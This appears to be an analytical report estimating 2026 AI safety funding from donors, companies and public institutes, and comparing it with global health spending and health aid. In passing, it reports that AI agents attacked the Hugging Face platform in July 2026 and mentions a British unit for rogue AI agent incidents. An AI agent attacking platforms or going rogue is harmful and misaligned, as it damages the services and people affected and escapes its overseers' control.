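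Some money could be counted as both AI safety and global health funding. Coefficient Giving has begun to invest in for-profit companies that work on AI and biosecurity. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bed nets, so that it has no financial stake in companies affected by the policies it supports. The charity says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

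The guesses are a bigger problem than the overlaps. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list. The programme covers the safety of AI models, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of it may belong in a narrow count. The $250 million figure assumes that more grants will follow before the end of the year.

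The money directed by Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises rich donors on where to give, is just as hard to estimate. An earlier edition of the bulletin forecast $350 million for 2026 by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The newer figure of $200 million comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Longview now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025, when it directed over $75 million to all causes.

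A more cautious sum counts only amounts that these funders have already reached or announced: $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $75 million for Longview, $30 million for Macroscopic (its 2025 level) and $60 million for Astralis, which said in August that it had raised about that much. This lowers the 2026 total from $1.85 billion to about $1.5 billion. Using Coefficient Giving's estimated disbursements of $510 million to $680 million instead of its commitments lowers the total further, to between $1.0 billion and $1.2 billion. That range is probably the best guide to what AI safety organisations can spend from these donors in 2026, though some of the other funders also promise money for several years at once.

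A separate source supports at least the order of magnitude. Hazell (2026) wrote in March, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, that grantmakers in the field were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and would soon direct more than $1 billion.

The totals from grant databases are larger because they cover many years. *Announcing Trace* introduced a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding going back to 2003. By 1 November 2026, under three months after its launch, the total had reached $3.5 billion. New grants explain some of the increase, and the rest probably came from adding older records. Manifund warns on *Trace* that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. The database is useful for finding out who funded an organisation, but its total can't be compared with a year's spending.

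### What the companies spend

The donor totals leave out the safety teams inside AI companies, which investors and customers pay for. The companies don't publish these budgets. The compiler of the earlier grant tally estimated them by asking what the same teams would cost as non-profits:

Annual cost = number of safety staff × average salary × 2

The multiplier accounts for costs other than pay, such as benefits, offices, travel and computing. The compiler chose 2 as a rule of thumb after looking at the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. The estimate for 2023 assumed between 10 and 40 safety staff at Anthropic, between 5 and 20 each at OpenAI and DeepMind, and between 5 and 15 at Conjecture, a London start-up. Each employee cost about $600,000 a year at Anthropic and OpenAI and less at the other two. The total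 for all four was $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

The same method gives about $224 million for 2026, assuming a cost of $600,000 a year for each of the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four companies. Hiring accounts for only part of the sevenfold rise from $32 million, because the 2026 figure also covers a different set of companies and uses a broader definition of safety work.

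The $224 million estimate for those 373 people is probably a minimum, mainly because of the cost of computing. A multiplier of 2 allows for about as much computing as a small non-profit buys, but safety researchers at a frontier company may need to train or run its largest models many times. Redwood Research, which runs experiments on models, had a multiplier of 3.3. With a salary of $300,000, that gives nearly $1 million a person and $370 million in total. Even this may be too low, since Redwood doesn't train frontier models.

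Pay has probably risen as well. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's letter that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. If the 373 people cost an average of $2 million each, the total would be about $750 million.

The estimate is less reliable as a minimum for spending on catastrophic risks, because Glass.ai defined safety so broadly. The 2025 lists gave 105 full-time equivalents for three of the companies, which would cost only $63 million at $600,000 each, excluding heavy computing. The range is therefore very wide, and only the companies could narrow it. They would still have to decide how much of a training run to count as safety spending when the same run both improves the product and makes it less likely to help with dangerous requests.

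Companies also give money and computing to outside researchers. In the largest recent example, the chip maker Nvidia promised in October 2026 to provide computing valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund mentions this promise but leaves it out of the table. Spread evenly, it would be worth $50 million a year, more than most of the listed funders gave in 2025. Cash programmes are smaller. The leading AI companies set up a fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million, but it now appears to be closing.

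The donors' commitments and $224 million of company spending total between $1.7 billion and $2.1 billion for 2026, excluding government spending. Little of the company money should overlap with the grants, because it pays for the companies' own employees.

### Is the field richly funded?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, thinks AI safety has plenty of money. She studied hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development, and traced much of their funding to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible (Fortune, 2025). The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She put their combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion. David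 Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, used her work to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map of the field's funding, totaling $2.879 billion. That amount is plausible, but it mixes past grants with projections, so it can't serve as an annual figure. The bulletin's amounts for 2025 and 2026 add up to $2.4 billion, while the $3.5 billion in Trace covers about two decades. A total near $3 billion could therefore describe a field that spends more than $1 billion a year or one that spends less than $200 million. Dividing the total by a number of years would also be wrong, because planned donations are not evenly spread and some may never arrive.

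The funding is highly concentrated. One grant-maker provides more than half of the money in the bulletin, and its main donors also fund two of the other entries. The commitments expected for 2026 are about 280 times what the field spent in 2016.

Before the new map appeared, Coefficient Giving had already argued that AI safety "remains underfunded relative to the scale of the risks". It compared the field with climate philanthropy, which totaled about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. The bulletin's total for 2025 is 4% to 6% of that amount, and its total for 2026 is 12% to 21%. The comparison will persuade only people who think the risks from AI are at least roughly as serious as those from climate change, and many of Weiss-Blatt's readers do not.

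Zvi (2025), an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. He reported that in 2025 there were more good ones than ever, and that many of the organisations were outgrowing what the fund could support. In a smaller 2026 grant round run under Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the $1 million available paid for only 33 projects.

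This evidence is limited because both the applicants and the reviewers work in the field and tend to agree that its work matters. Outside reviewers might have endorsed far fewer projects. Still, it shows that the field had not run out of projects its own advisers wanted to fund, even as its budget grew. Coefficient Giving says it still rejects many good proposals, but it has an interest in saying so because it recruits other donors.

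### Political spending

Some of the largest totals cited for AI safety funding include political spending. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report from the Bull Moose Project, an American conservative group. The group claimed that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. It also claimed that more than $611 million had gone to candidates, political groups that hide their donors, and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy called the New York Post article deceptive.

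The $5.9 billion total for this network is far too high for AI safety alone and probably includes a lot of spending on other causes. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion in its entire history, including its large programmes in global health and animal welfare (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The broader Trace database, which covers more than 800 funders, lists $3.5 billion for AI safety.

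The narrow count includes organisations whose declared purpose is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, so it can include political spending. A non-profit that drafts a bill on AI testing and lobbies for it qualifies, and several funders in the bulletin support such work. A gift to a candidate who favours AI regulation doesn't qualify, because the candidate also campaigns on other issues, such as taxes and immigration. A campaign committee that exists only to elect supporters of AI safety laws is a borderline case. Its purpose qualifies, but it may spend much of its budget on advertisements about other subjects, and opponents can cancel its effect by spending as much.

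Election spending is better left out of the AI safety total when comparing it with global health, because development assistance for health does not include donations to politicians who support foreign aid. Counting campaign money only for AI safety would make the gap look smaller than it is. An estimate of the movement's influence in Washington should include that money, preferably alongside what the AI industry spends on politics.

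### Dependence on AI wealth

Future giving for AI safety may depend heavily on fortunes made at AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (AI Coachella Valley, *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge 80% of Wealth to Philanthropy*, 2026). Each had about $3.7 billion in January 2026, or $26 billion in total, so the pledge was worth about $21 billion. Anthropic also matches donations by its employees, many of whom hold shares. None of this money has to go to AI safety.

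Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so much of this wealth can't be spent until the companies list on a stock exchange. In early September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both still planned to list later in the year. Companies commonly stop employees from selling shares for some months after a listing, so even an autumn listing would probably provide little cash for charities before 2027.

News coverage of these plans often mentions $40 billion a year in new giving. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. In his interview with Smith, Berger said that if donors spent 10% of this a year, as she had assumed, they would give about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Ten percent of $370 billion is $37 billion. Stan (2026),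 in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that the figure is a projection that depends on both companies listing.

Other estimates of the new wealth vary widely. Fortune (2026) cited roughly $300 billion for philanthropy over several years, compared with total American giving of $617 billion in 2025. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile article, put the equity pledged to charity at well over $100 billion. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) forecast tens of billions for causes linked to effective altruism.

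Donors may also spend more slowly than Ransohoff assumed. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that they will behave much like earlier donors, with payouts "closer to the floor than the ceiling". American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, payouts from $370 billion would come to $18.5 billion a year.

The $40 billion is for all causes, and nobody knows what share AI safety would get. Even 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year would be $1.85 billion, as much as all the donors in the bulletin may give in 2026. Other causes are already competing for the money. FarmKind, which raises money to fight factory farming, collected $2.3 million in a recent campaign, and people involved in the campaign have held dinners about factory farming for employees of AI companies.

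A fall in AI valuations would reduce these sums and could delay the listings. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the companies therefore now depends on their valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI investigate how its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But Redwood depends less on AI valuations than she suggests, since its largest known grants come from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors made their fortune at Facebook.

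The same applies to most of the field's current budget. In the bulletin, only the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, or 13% of the 2026 total, comes directly from the shares of a frontier company. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, expected a financial crash far bigger than the collapse of FTX, but did not think funding would disappear. That is plausible for existing budgets, although a crash in AI shares would probably shrink other technology fortunes too, including those made at Facebook.

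FTX's charitable fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. When FTX went bankrupt that November, many recipients of later grants had to return the money. A fall in share prices would be less severe than a bankruptcy, because donors do not usually have to take back money they have already given, but it could leave them unable to give what they have promised.

The greater danger is that organisations grow in expectation of money that does not arrive. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding its grants partly to prepare the field for a possible wave of new donors, and many of its grantees are hiring quickly as a result. Grants that last two or three years would protect them at first. If AI valuations then fell and the new donors did not appear, existing donors would have to support a much larger field or let parts of it close. The harm would depend on why valuations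 fell. If AI progress had stalled, there would be more time to deal with the risks, but if investors had merely overpaid for companies whose models kept improving, the field would shrink while the risks continued to grow.

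## Public institutes and national differences in AI safety

The totals for donors and companies exclude government spending. Public institutes that test AI models or enforce rules about them will probably spend between $100 million and $220 million in 2026, compared with the $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion from private donors that AI safety organisations can spend. Britain accounts for more than half of the public money, although most frontier companies are American.

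| Body | Founded | Yearly budget | Staff | Legal powers over companies | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | £60 million ($80 million), before a recent increase | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | None | Testing models before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2023 | $10 million | A few dozen (inferred) | None | Testing models, supporting standards |
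| EU AI Office | January 2024 | About $28 million (estimated from staff) | Over 140, of whom 71 work on safety or compliance | Can demand information and access, and impose fines | Enforcing the EU's AI law |
| China's CnAISDA | February 2025 | None of its own | None of its own | None known | Linking existing institutions |

The dollar figures for Britain use the rate of $1.34 to the pound implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

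### Britain and the United States

The British institute was the first of its kind. In 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and gave it a new team on criminal misuse (Thian, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, well above the 75 FTEs in the 2025 lists of safety organisations.

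The British science ministry gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The plan was meant to maintain current operations, but inflation reduces the value of a flat budget. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the Budget confirmed it a few days later. Neither announcement specified how many years the money would cover. If the institute received it all in one year, its budget would triple to £180 million, but spread over three years, the money would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

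The American centre started in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its purpose has also changed. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed in March include spreading the use of American AI and tracking competition with China, so not all of the centre's work belongs in a narrow count of AI safety.

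CAISI received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which is consistent with the latter's planned £60 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The sixfold figure may come from dividing pounds by dollars without converting the currencies. Britain spends over a dollar per resident on its institute, about forty times the roughly three cents per resident that the United States spends.

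In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration requests $27 million for CAISI, whose existing budget is $11 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the House had drafted its version of NIST's 2027 budget by June 2026, but the two chambers had not yet agreed on one.

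Of the 34 new posts in the request, 28 are for scientists, engineers and other technical specialists, including five evaluation scientists and two experts in offensive hacking. Only one is for a standards architect, and the other five are for managers and administrators. NIST counts the 34 posts as 25 FTEs because it expects some to stay empty for part of the year. The increase of $16 million comes to about $640,000 per FTE, close to the earlier estimate of $600,000 for a safety researcher at a frontier company. Less than a quarter of the increase is for salaries, and most of the rest is for contracts, equipment and other running costs.

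White House intervention, as well as a lack of money, is holding the centre back. The White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In its budget request, NIST had promised to publish eight testing reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this closeness might bring the centre more money and attention, while critics feared it would allow politicians or companies to influence the findings.

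Neither institute can force a company to submit a model or fix a fault. Transformer reports that the British institute has more influence than CAISI, partly because it works with regulators and the intelligence services. Recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses that the British testers found but none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about CAISI's technical ability, because the companies chose what to include and some of the American work may be secret.

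### The European Union

The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD. Unlike the British and American institutes, it enforces a law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the providers of general-purpose AI models, get access to the models for testing, and require companies to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for these providers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems.

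The European AI Office's total of more than 140 staff overstates how many people work on safety. The European Commission lists six units in the Office, and four of them deal with subjects such as robotics, innovation and health. The AI Safety unit examines how the most advanced models handle risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, while the Regulation and Compliance unit works on applying the law. The two units together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

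About half of the 71 people work in the safety unit, which had 36 just before the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That leaves around 35 for compliance. The Commission had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

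The Office used its powers within a month by sending its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Office asked developers of leading models about safety, security and outside testing. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test a model itself.

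The EU AI Office probably does not have enough people to do this often. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units in 2027, bringing them to around 111. A regulator can make companies produce much of the evidence, so it does not need to match their staff numbers, but it does need enough specialists to recognise a poor answer.

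### The international network

Japan, Singapore and South Korea each set up an institute in 2024 inside an existing public agency or research centre. The institutes test models and publish guidance, but they are not regulators. That November, the three countries joined Britain, the United States, the EU and four other countries in founding the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The network is mainly a forum for technical cooperation. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model, often in different languages. If two institutes get different results, they can check whether the model behaves differently in each language or the testers scored its answers differently. Shared methods could keep a company from facing several incompatible tests of the same risk, but no one is obliged to use them.

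A treaty organisation such as the World Health Organization has a firmer basis than the network. Its members owe assessed contributions, dues set by an agreed formula. They have also formally accepted its mandate by treaty, and a permanent secretariat carries out the work between meetings. The network has no comparable dues or authority over its members, and its technical work depends on staff employed by national governments.

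The American government could rename its institute, dismiss the director and stop publication without anyone else's consent. Treaty organisations can also lose members and money, but a policy change by one government does not by itself alter their mandate. The EU AI Office falls between a national institute and a treaty organisation. EU member states pay into a common budget and the AI Act applies in all of them, but the Office has no authority over how the American or Chinese governments supervise their own companies.

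### China

China does substantial AI safety research but has very few independent organisations that do it. Its counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of people already employed at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions. The largest institutions that work on safety are state-owned or state-backed, and none works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Lab, which comes closest, also develops its own family of models.

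In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, Nick Corvino attributed the shortage of independent safety work mainly to a lack of money, not a lack of concern about AI. He wrote that such work had "basically no money". He had met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time, but they had no career options beyond a few posts and poorly funded doctoral places.

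Chinese billionaires have about $2.2 trillion, roughly a quarter of what American billionaires have. The gap in charitable giving is far larger. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies provided 77% of the Chinese donations, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education.

The law reinforces this pattern. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee them. After it took effect, many Chinese non-profits that had received 80–90% of their money from abroad came to raise that share within China. An American donor who wanted to fund an independent safety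 group in Beijing would therefore need a willing recipient and an arrangement acceptable to the government.

Corvino's account is plausible, though it relies partly on his own contacts and nobody has published a total for what independent Chinese groups receive. His estimate for Western philanthropy, $250 million to $600 million a year, is consistent with the roughly $570 million that the main donors gave in 2025.

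China produces a fair amount of AI safety research despite having little philanthropic funding for it. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). These are almost certainly monthly figures, since Concordia also identified 28 key research groups, and a running total of 57 would mean that each had only ever published about two papers. At the April rate, China would produce nearly 700 papers a year.

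The 58% increase in ten months is less certain. Researchers often finish papers just before conference deadlines, so one month can be unusually busy, and the word "around" suggests that the June figure may be an average. Comparing the same month in consecutive years would be better evidence of growth.

Of the 28 groups, 20 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one paper in ten. A narrow count, which recorded only one technical group in China, would miss most of these researchers. Counting organisations and donations therefore understates Chinese safety research more than British or American research. Such counts are a better guide to how little room Chinese researchers have to pursue questions that neither the state nor a university department supports. Corvino argues that small Western non-profits made room for unusual ideas about AI risk before governments took those ideas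 seriously.

### What public money adds

The lower estimate below counts only bodies that test advanced models or assess their risks. The higher one adds related work at the same agencies and assumes that Britain spreads its extra £120 million over three years from 2026/27. Both estimates for the EU assume a cost of $200,000 per employee, excluding heavy computing.

| Government | Lower estimate for 2026 ($ million) | Higher estimate for 2026 ($ million) |
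|---|---|---|
| Britain | 80 (planned budget) | 134 (with a third of the increase) |
| United States | 10 (CAISI) | 56 (all of NIST's AI work) |
| European Union | 7 (safety unit) | 28 (whole AI Office) |
| Sum | 97 | 218 |

Public money on this scale equals 8% to 22% of the private donations that AI safety organisations can spend in 2026. The sums exclude the Asian institutes and government research grants to universities, so even the higher one is probably too low for a broad count. They also exclude two new British programmes. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £40 million for a unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, which arguably counts as AI safety spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes a £165 million AI biosecurity programme, which fits better under pandemic preparedness.

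In 2025 the public bodies in the lower estimate cost about $106 million, equal to 19% of what the main donors gave. Their planned budgets then stayed roughly flat while donors' commitments about tripled, so this figure fell to 5% or 6%. The donor totals count multi-year grants in full, and counting Britain's £120 million the same way would raise the later figure to between 14% and 17%.

The institutes add less to the headcount than to the money, because the narrow count already includes the British institute. Adding its 100 technical staff would count most of them twice.

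## The size of global health

The world spent about $10.6 trillion on health in 2023. Development assistance for health probably came to about $44 billion in 2025, less than half of one percent of that total. Research on the diseases that mainly affect poor countries receives about $4 billion a year. Any comparison with AI safety therefore depends heavily on which of these amounts it uses.

### Total health spending

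The standard total for global health spending comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health. Its *From Surge to Slowdown* (2025) reports $10.6 trillion, or 10% of the world's economic output. The total for 2022 was $9.8 trillion, according to Xinhua's *First decline in global health spending since 2000* (2024), a fall in real terms that came as emergency spending on COVID-19 receded. In 2023, inflation-adjusted spending per person rose again in countries at every income level.

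The figures follow the System of Health Accounts 2011, a common set of accounting rules that covers all health spending in a country over a set period (Our World in Data, 2026). WHO works from government expenditure records and official statistics and fills the gaps with estimates (WHO, *Global Health Expenditure Database*, 2025). Totals are probably more reliable for countries with national health insurance than for countries where many patients pay clinics in cash.

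Aid is a tiny share of world health spending but a large share in poor countries. In 2023 it made up 32% of health spending in low-income countries, and in nearly 70% of them it exceeded the government's own health spending. In 35 aid-reliant countries for which WHO examined detailed accounts, over half of the aid went to preventive care, such as immunisation and disease surveillance, and aid paid for more than 70% of their preventive care. AI safety is also mostly an attempt to prevent harm, which is one more reason to compare it with health aid rather than with total health spending.

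### Development assistance for health

IHME, a research centre at the University of Washington, produces the most detailed estimates of health aid. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, *The Lancet*, July 2025) estimated that donors provided $80.3 billion in 2021, during the pandemic, and $49.6 billion in 2024. It projected $38.4 billion for 2025, 22% less than in 2024. All amounts are in 2023 dollars.

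The forecast for 2025 now looks too low. In Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (October 2026), IHME researchers put that year's fall at 12% and estimated a further fall of 5% in 2026. Starting from $49.6 billion in 2024, those percentages give about $44 billion in 2025 and $41 billion in 2026. The true amounts could differ somewhat, because IHME may also have revised its figure for 2024. With the smaller fall, dividing health aid for 2024 by AI safety money for 2025 would overstate the ratio by about 14%, rather than the 27% to 29% implied by the estimates IHME made in 2025.

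The forecast was too low mainly because it underestimated American aid. Apeagyei and colleagues had to work from announced budgets, so they assumed a 62% cut in American payments through most channels, in line with a White House proposal. They expected $4.8 billion of American health aid in 2025. Yet the United States paid out $4.6 billion that year for HIV programmes alone, according to *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*, a report by the American research organisation KFF and the United Nations AIDS programme. IHME now reports that American health aid fell by $668 million, or 8%, in 2026, which implies a total of about $8.4 billion in 2025. That is still around $6 billion less than in 2024, enough to explain the whole 12% fall.

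The new estimate may change too. Early in 2026, Joe Dieleman, who leads this work at IHME, said the cuts were turning out "bigger than we expected, not less", according to Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo*. By October, his team had greatly lowered its estimate of the cuts.

Other totals for health aid are much smaller because they cover fewer donors. OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) gives $17.6 billion for 2024, about a third of IHME's figure for that year. The OECD figure includes only what the 30 or so governments on the OECD's aid committee spend directly on health and population services in other countries. IHME also counts their contributions to international agencies, loans from development banks and private giving.

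The measured size of the cuts also depends on which total is used. The OECD projects a fall of 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, whereas IHME's new estimates imply 16%. Both can be right, because governments made most of the cuts while development banks and the Gates Foundation increased their spending in 2026.

Low-income countries' share of health aid fell from close to 70% in the early 2000s to less than 40% today, according to the Center for Global Development's *It's Time for Health Aid to Refocus on the Poorest Countries*. The share fell partly because many countries have grown rich enough that they are no longer classified as low-income.

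### How IHME counts a dollar

IHME's researchers trace money from the original donor, through the agency that pays it out, to the health problem it is meant to address. They use the OECD's database of aid projects, the online records of large agencies, and the financial statements of charities and foundations.

The donors include national governments, the Gates Foundation and other private philanthropists. The 2025 study added eight European countries, including Poland and Czechia, but together they gave only $164 million. China does not officially report its health aid, so IHME estimated it at $698 million for 2025. India and South Africa do not report theirs either, and the total probably misses some of what they give.

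Development banks provide some health aid as loans to poor countries, and they can lend the money again when the countries repay it. IHME counts the new loans as health aid. In its first estimate for 2025, loans made up most of the $3.9 billion that passed through the banks, which was about a tenth of all health aid. Private donors, including the Gates Foundation, supplied about $11.9 billion, or 31% of all health aid, and this is the part most similar to the philanthropic money in AI safety.

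The same dollar often passes through several organisations. Suppose Norway gives $100 million to Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, and Gavi passes $60 million of it to UNICEF to deliver them. Adding up what each of the three spent or passed on would give $260 million. IHME uses the agencies' accounts to trace their income to its source, then removes transfers between them, so it counts only the original $100 million. Its total includes the cost of administering grants and loans.

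The researchers assign money to diseases by searching project descriptions for keywords, which they have sorted into ten broad health areas and 61 narrower programmes. A project described as distributing bed nets would presumably count as malaria control. The method can cover a huge number of projects, but it depends on what donors write. A vague description, such as "support for district services", contains little that the search can match.

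By this method, 24% of all health aid in the 2000s went to HIV/AIDS, 18% to strengthening health systems (for example, by training staff), and 14% to the health of newborns and children.

### Research on neglected diseases

Since AI safety spends much of its money on research, its closest counterpart in global health may be research on neglected diseases, which mainly affect people too poor to be a profitable market for drug companies. In the annual G-FINDER survey, funders report how much they spend on developing drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests for these diseases.

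The total for 2023 was $4.17 billion, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). Governments supplied 63% of the money, the lowest share the survey has recorded.

The G-FINDER survey's totals depend on who responds. Reported funding was $29 million lower in 2023 than in 2022, but $70 million lower after adjusting for a slight increase in participation. The lists of AI safety organisations have the same weakness to a greater degree. G-FINDER has the advantage of years of practice and steady funding from the Gates Foundation, which has paid for it from the start, according to Our World in Data. The survey also captures most funding in its field because the large funders take part.

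Adding the $4.17 billion to health aid without checking for overlaps could count some money twice. The Gates Foundation is a major donor to both, and IHME's total includes $247 million spent by a coalition that develops vaccines against epidemics.

### The main institutions

WHO sets international health standards, advises governments and coordinates the response to outbreaks, but it does not run national health services. The Global Fund collects money from donors and makes grants for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Gavi does something similar for vaccines. The World Bank mainly lends money to governments. The Gates Foundation runs its own grant programmes and also supports most of the others.

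The table shows how much health aid each of them paid out, according to Apeagyei and colleagues. It leaves out transfers between agencies.

| Institution | 2024 ($ billion) | First estimate for 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gates Foundation, own programmes | not given | 4.4 |
| World Bank | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| WHO | not given | 3.4 |
| Gavi | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The 2025 figures for the Global Fund and Gavi are probably too low, because they assume large American cuts, including no American money for Gavi that year. In IHME's latest estimates, Gavi's payments fall by 15%, or $447 million, in 2026, which implies about $3.0 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in 2026. The new figures may also include money that Gavi passes on to other agencies.

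The Gates Foundation gives more to global health than its row shows. In 2025 it gave another $1.1 billion through other organisations, including $493 million through WHO, which was more than any of the leading donor countries gave WHO. Its total budget is about $9 billion a year, but some of that goes to other causes, such as farming and American schools.

WHO's income is also larger than its core budget, which excludes emergency operations. The agency proposed cutting the core budget for 2026–27 by 14%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Global health financing needs a reset* (2026). That left about $4.2 billion for the two years, or $2.1 billion a year.

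### Counting the people

WHO estimated that the world had about 65 million health workers in 2020, including some 29 million nurses and 13 million doctors. The $10.6 trillion pays for these workers, most of whom treat patients in their own country and would not say they work in global health. WHO expected a shortage of about 10 million health workers by 2030, concentrated in poorer countries.

There is no comparable count of the people whose jobs depend on health aid, who range from epidemiologists in Geneva to nurses in Malawi whose clinics run on foreign grants. A rough calculation, using guesses for the share of aid spent on staff and their average cost, gives the order of magnitude. If half of the $44 billion in 2025 paid for staff at an average cost of $20,000 a year, donors supported about 1.1 million full-time jobs. At an average of $50,000, they supported 440,000.

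WHO itself is small by comparison, with about 9,400 staff at the start of 2025. It expected to lose roughly a quarter of them by mid-2026 through job cuts, retirements and other departures. That would leave about 7,000, fewer than the 8,000 in Qureshi's comparison with AI safety. The Jakarta Post reported that UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, planned to halve its staff and work in 36 countries instead of 75.

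### What the 2025 cuts did

Early reports of the American cuts overstated how much money would be lost. *Reductions in development assistance for health funding threaten decades of progress* (MacPherson, Nliwasa and Choko, 2025) described cuts of more than 83% to the $42.4 billion budget of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). IHME's latest figures imply that American health aid fell by about 40% in 2025. The figures differ partly because USAID also paid for work outside health, and partly because some programmes continued to receive money Congress had already approved.

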